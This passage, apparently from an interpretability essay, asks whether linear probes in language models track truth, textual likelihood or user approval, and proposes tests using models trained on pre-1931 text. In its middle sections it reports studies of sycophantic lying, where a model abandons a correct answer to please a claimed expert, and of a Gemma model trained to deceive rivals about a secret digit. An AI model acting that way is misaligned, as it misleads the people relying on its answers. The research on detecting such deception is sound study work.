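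On the other side, whether a sentence is true depends on what it means as well as how the world is, so defining truth from physics would require a theory of meaning for the whole language. Whether a string of characters occurs in a set of files is much easier to define in physical terms. True statements about cities, prime numbers and Spanish words also seem to have little in common, and some philosophers hold that truth has no underlying nature at all. But this argument favours only the narrow text reading, on which the feature represents whether a string occurs in the files. The broader text reading covers whatever the text makes likely, and defining that from physics would also take a long chain of definitions.

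It is uncertain how properties should be ranked by naturalness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* points out that the order may change with the methods we allow for building complex predicates. Some philosophers regard the whole ranking as a projection of human interests onto the world. We can probably say that truth is more natural than a property with an arbitrary exception attached, but not that it is more natural than every plausible rival. Falsehood, for instance, is the negation of truth, so naturalness does little to rule out the reading on which the feature represents falsehood.

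A property can also be natural in the world but hard for a network to compute, or easy to compute but not natural. "Has an even number of letters" is easy to define, but may be hard to compute for a model that receives tokens instead of letters. A model can probably detect "sounds like an encyclopaedia" easily, although the property is hard to define. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) discusses a "parochial" form of eligibility, among others, and we could imagine a form that ranks properties by how easily a particular network can compute them.

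That standard would probably favour the text reading, at least for simple facts. In the miniature world of Ravfogel and colleagues, the network only had to compare a statement with an association it had memorised. But one fact about where Paris is can explain thousands of sentences about hotels, trains and elections, so representing the fact might be simpler for a large network. Either way, a defender of eligibility has to say whether simplicity depends on the structure of the world or on how the network computes. Lewis chose the structure of the world, but developers who want to predict how a feature will respond to new statements have more reason to care about what is simple for the network.

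### Generalisation across kinds of truth

Researchers can't measure naturalness directly, but they can test whether a direction found using one set of statements also separates true from false statements in another. A direction that marked truth for cities and something unrelated for chemistry would fail this test, just as predictions based on "grue" would fail after 2100.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* applies the test to Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. It also includes two kinds of lying and three existing tests of deception. In sycophantic lying, the model gives up its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement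 counts as the lie.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data used to train it. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on one another's data, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, barely better than guessing. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it tended to rank examples in the wrong order. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each of them. A general direction therefore exists, even though training on one kind of data does not find it.

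It is less clear what the general direction means. Frodo never existed, so the sentence about him is true only according to a book. The text reading explains why that sentence should score like a fact about Paris, but the truth reading explains it only if we add "in the story" to the sentence. In the expectation-inverted set, the probe trained on everything has to classify false statements as honest, so it can't be marking truth alone.

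The sycophancy result also gives some support to the approval reading. The researchers compared two answers to the same question, asked by the same supposed expert, and in both cases the model gave the answer that the user preferred. In one version of the data, they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so the sycophantic answer was false and the other was true. The factual probes barely separated the two, as we would expect if the feature marked what this user would accept rather than what was true. But the model may have taken the expert's opinion as evidence and changed its estimate of what was true.

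### The most general direction and the most used one

The paper also compares general and specific directions by steering the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measuring the log probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of data raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. When the model was already very confident in the right answer, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11 respectively. These effects are small, since a change of 0.05 raises the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by only about 5%.

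Generalisation may therefore fail to identify the truth feature, because the direction that best tracks truth across subjects may not be the one the model uses most. The paper suggests that a general direction could be a mixture of specific ones, with only the specific ones affecting the output. Similarly, the average of the thermometers in a house may follow the weather better than any single thermometer, even though each radiator responds only to the one in its own room. If the model works this way, the general direction would be something the researchers calculated, and the vehicles would be several features with narrower contents, such as truth about geography.

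The comparison was not quite fair, because the questions tested factual knowledge while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Testing steering on each subject in turn would be fairer.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a gap between tracking and use in another setting. In two models that had received only pre-training, probes perfectly separated true from false negated statements about geography, but one model's answers followed the truth only weakly and the other's tended to go against it. Further training largely corrected the answers. The probes had therefore found a good candidate for truth in both models if content depends on what a state tracks, but a much weaker one, until the later training, if content depends on how the model uses that state.

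### Statements on which the readings disagree

Testing a probe on more statements cannot show whether it detects truth or another property that agrees with truth on all of them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which a model learns a secret digit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true digit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be detecting either. In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to deceive every rival, such a probe scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, ranking them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. This second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have detected a copy of the digit from the prompt, but the first probe's low score clearly did not mean that the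 model had lost the true digit.

To separate truth from the text and approval readings, researchers similarly need statements that contradict prevailing text or opinion but have been shown to be true, either later or by an independent check. The table gives the value each reading predicts, assuming the model has worked out the truth.

| Statement | How we know | Truth | Text reading | Approval reading |
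|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The continents slowly move", for a model trained on text up to 1913 | Later discovery | High | Low | Low, for readers of the time |
| "Light waves travel through an aether", for the same model | Later discovery | Low | High | High, for readers of the time |
| "This library has a function called load_table", when only old documentation says so | Running the code | Low | High | High |
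| "91 is a prime number" | Calculation | Low | Low | High, for hurried raters |

Models for the first two rows already exist. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model trained on text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" that has the same design but was trained on web text. Researchers could give this larger model and its twin the same statements and compare their truth features.

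Later text can leak into such models' training data, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. The larger one contains information about the United Nations, founded in 1945. If its truth feature were high for a statement of a later discovery, researchers would have to check that no leaked document had reported it.

Researchers should also fix the direction before looking at the disputed statements. Jayabahu gave one model 14 system prompts and found that probes retrained for each prompt scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single unchanged probe never scored below 0.875. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that modern truths rejected in a persona's era score lower after Open Character Training, but only with retrained probes. An unchanged probe can also mislead if training has rotated the direction, so it makes sense to report results from both.

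A high value of the 1913 model's feature on "The continents slowly move" would be much more informative than a low one, because it would count against a narrow text reading. If the value is low, the feature may mean what the text asserts, or it may mean truth in a model that shares the mistake of its time. Researchers should therefore choose statements whose truth the model has some chance of working out. Old atlases and geology books describe the matching coastlines and fossils that later supported continental drift, and a coding model can read the library's source code.

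Even then, a broad text reading could survive. If the old books contain enough evidence for continental drift, one could say that the training text made it likely all along, although hardly any of its authors believed it. Facts that left no trace in the text can't be used to test this reading, because the model has no way to respond to them. Researchers can also include only statements whose truth somebody has established, so truth agrees with the result of the best available check on every test item. A feature that tracked this result would therefore pass, and nobody can yet label the statements on which it might differ from truth.
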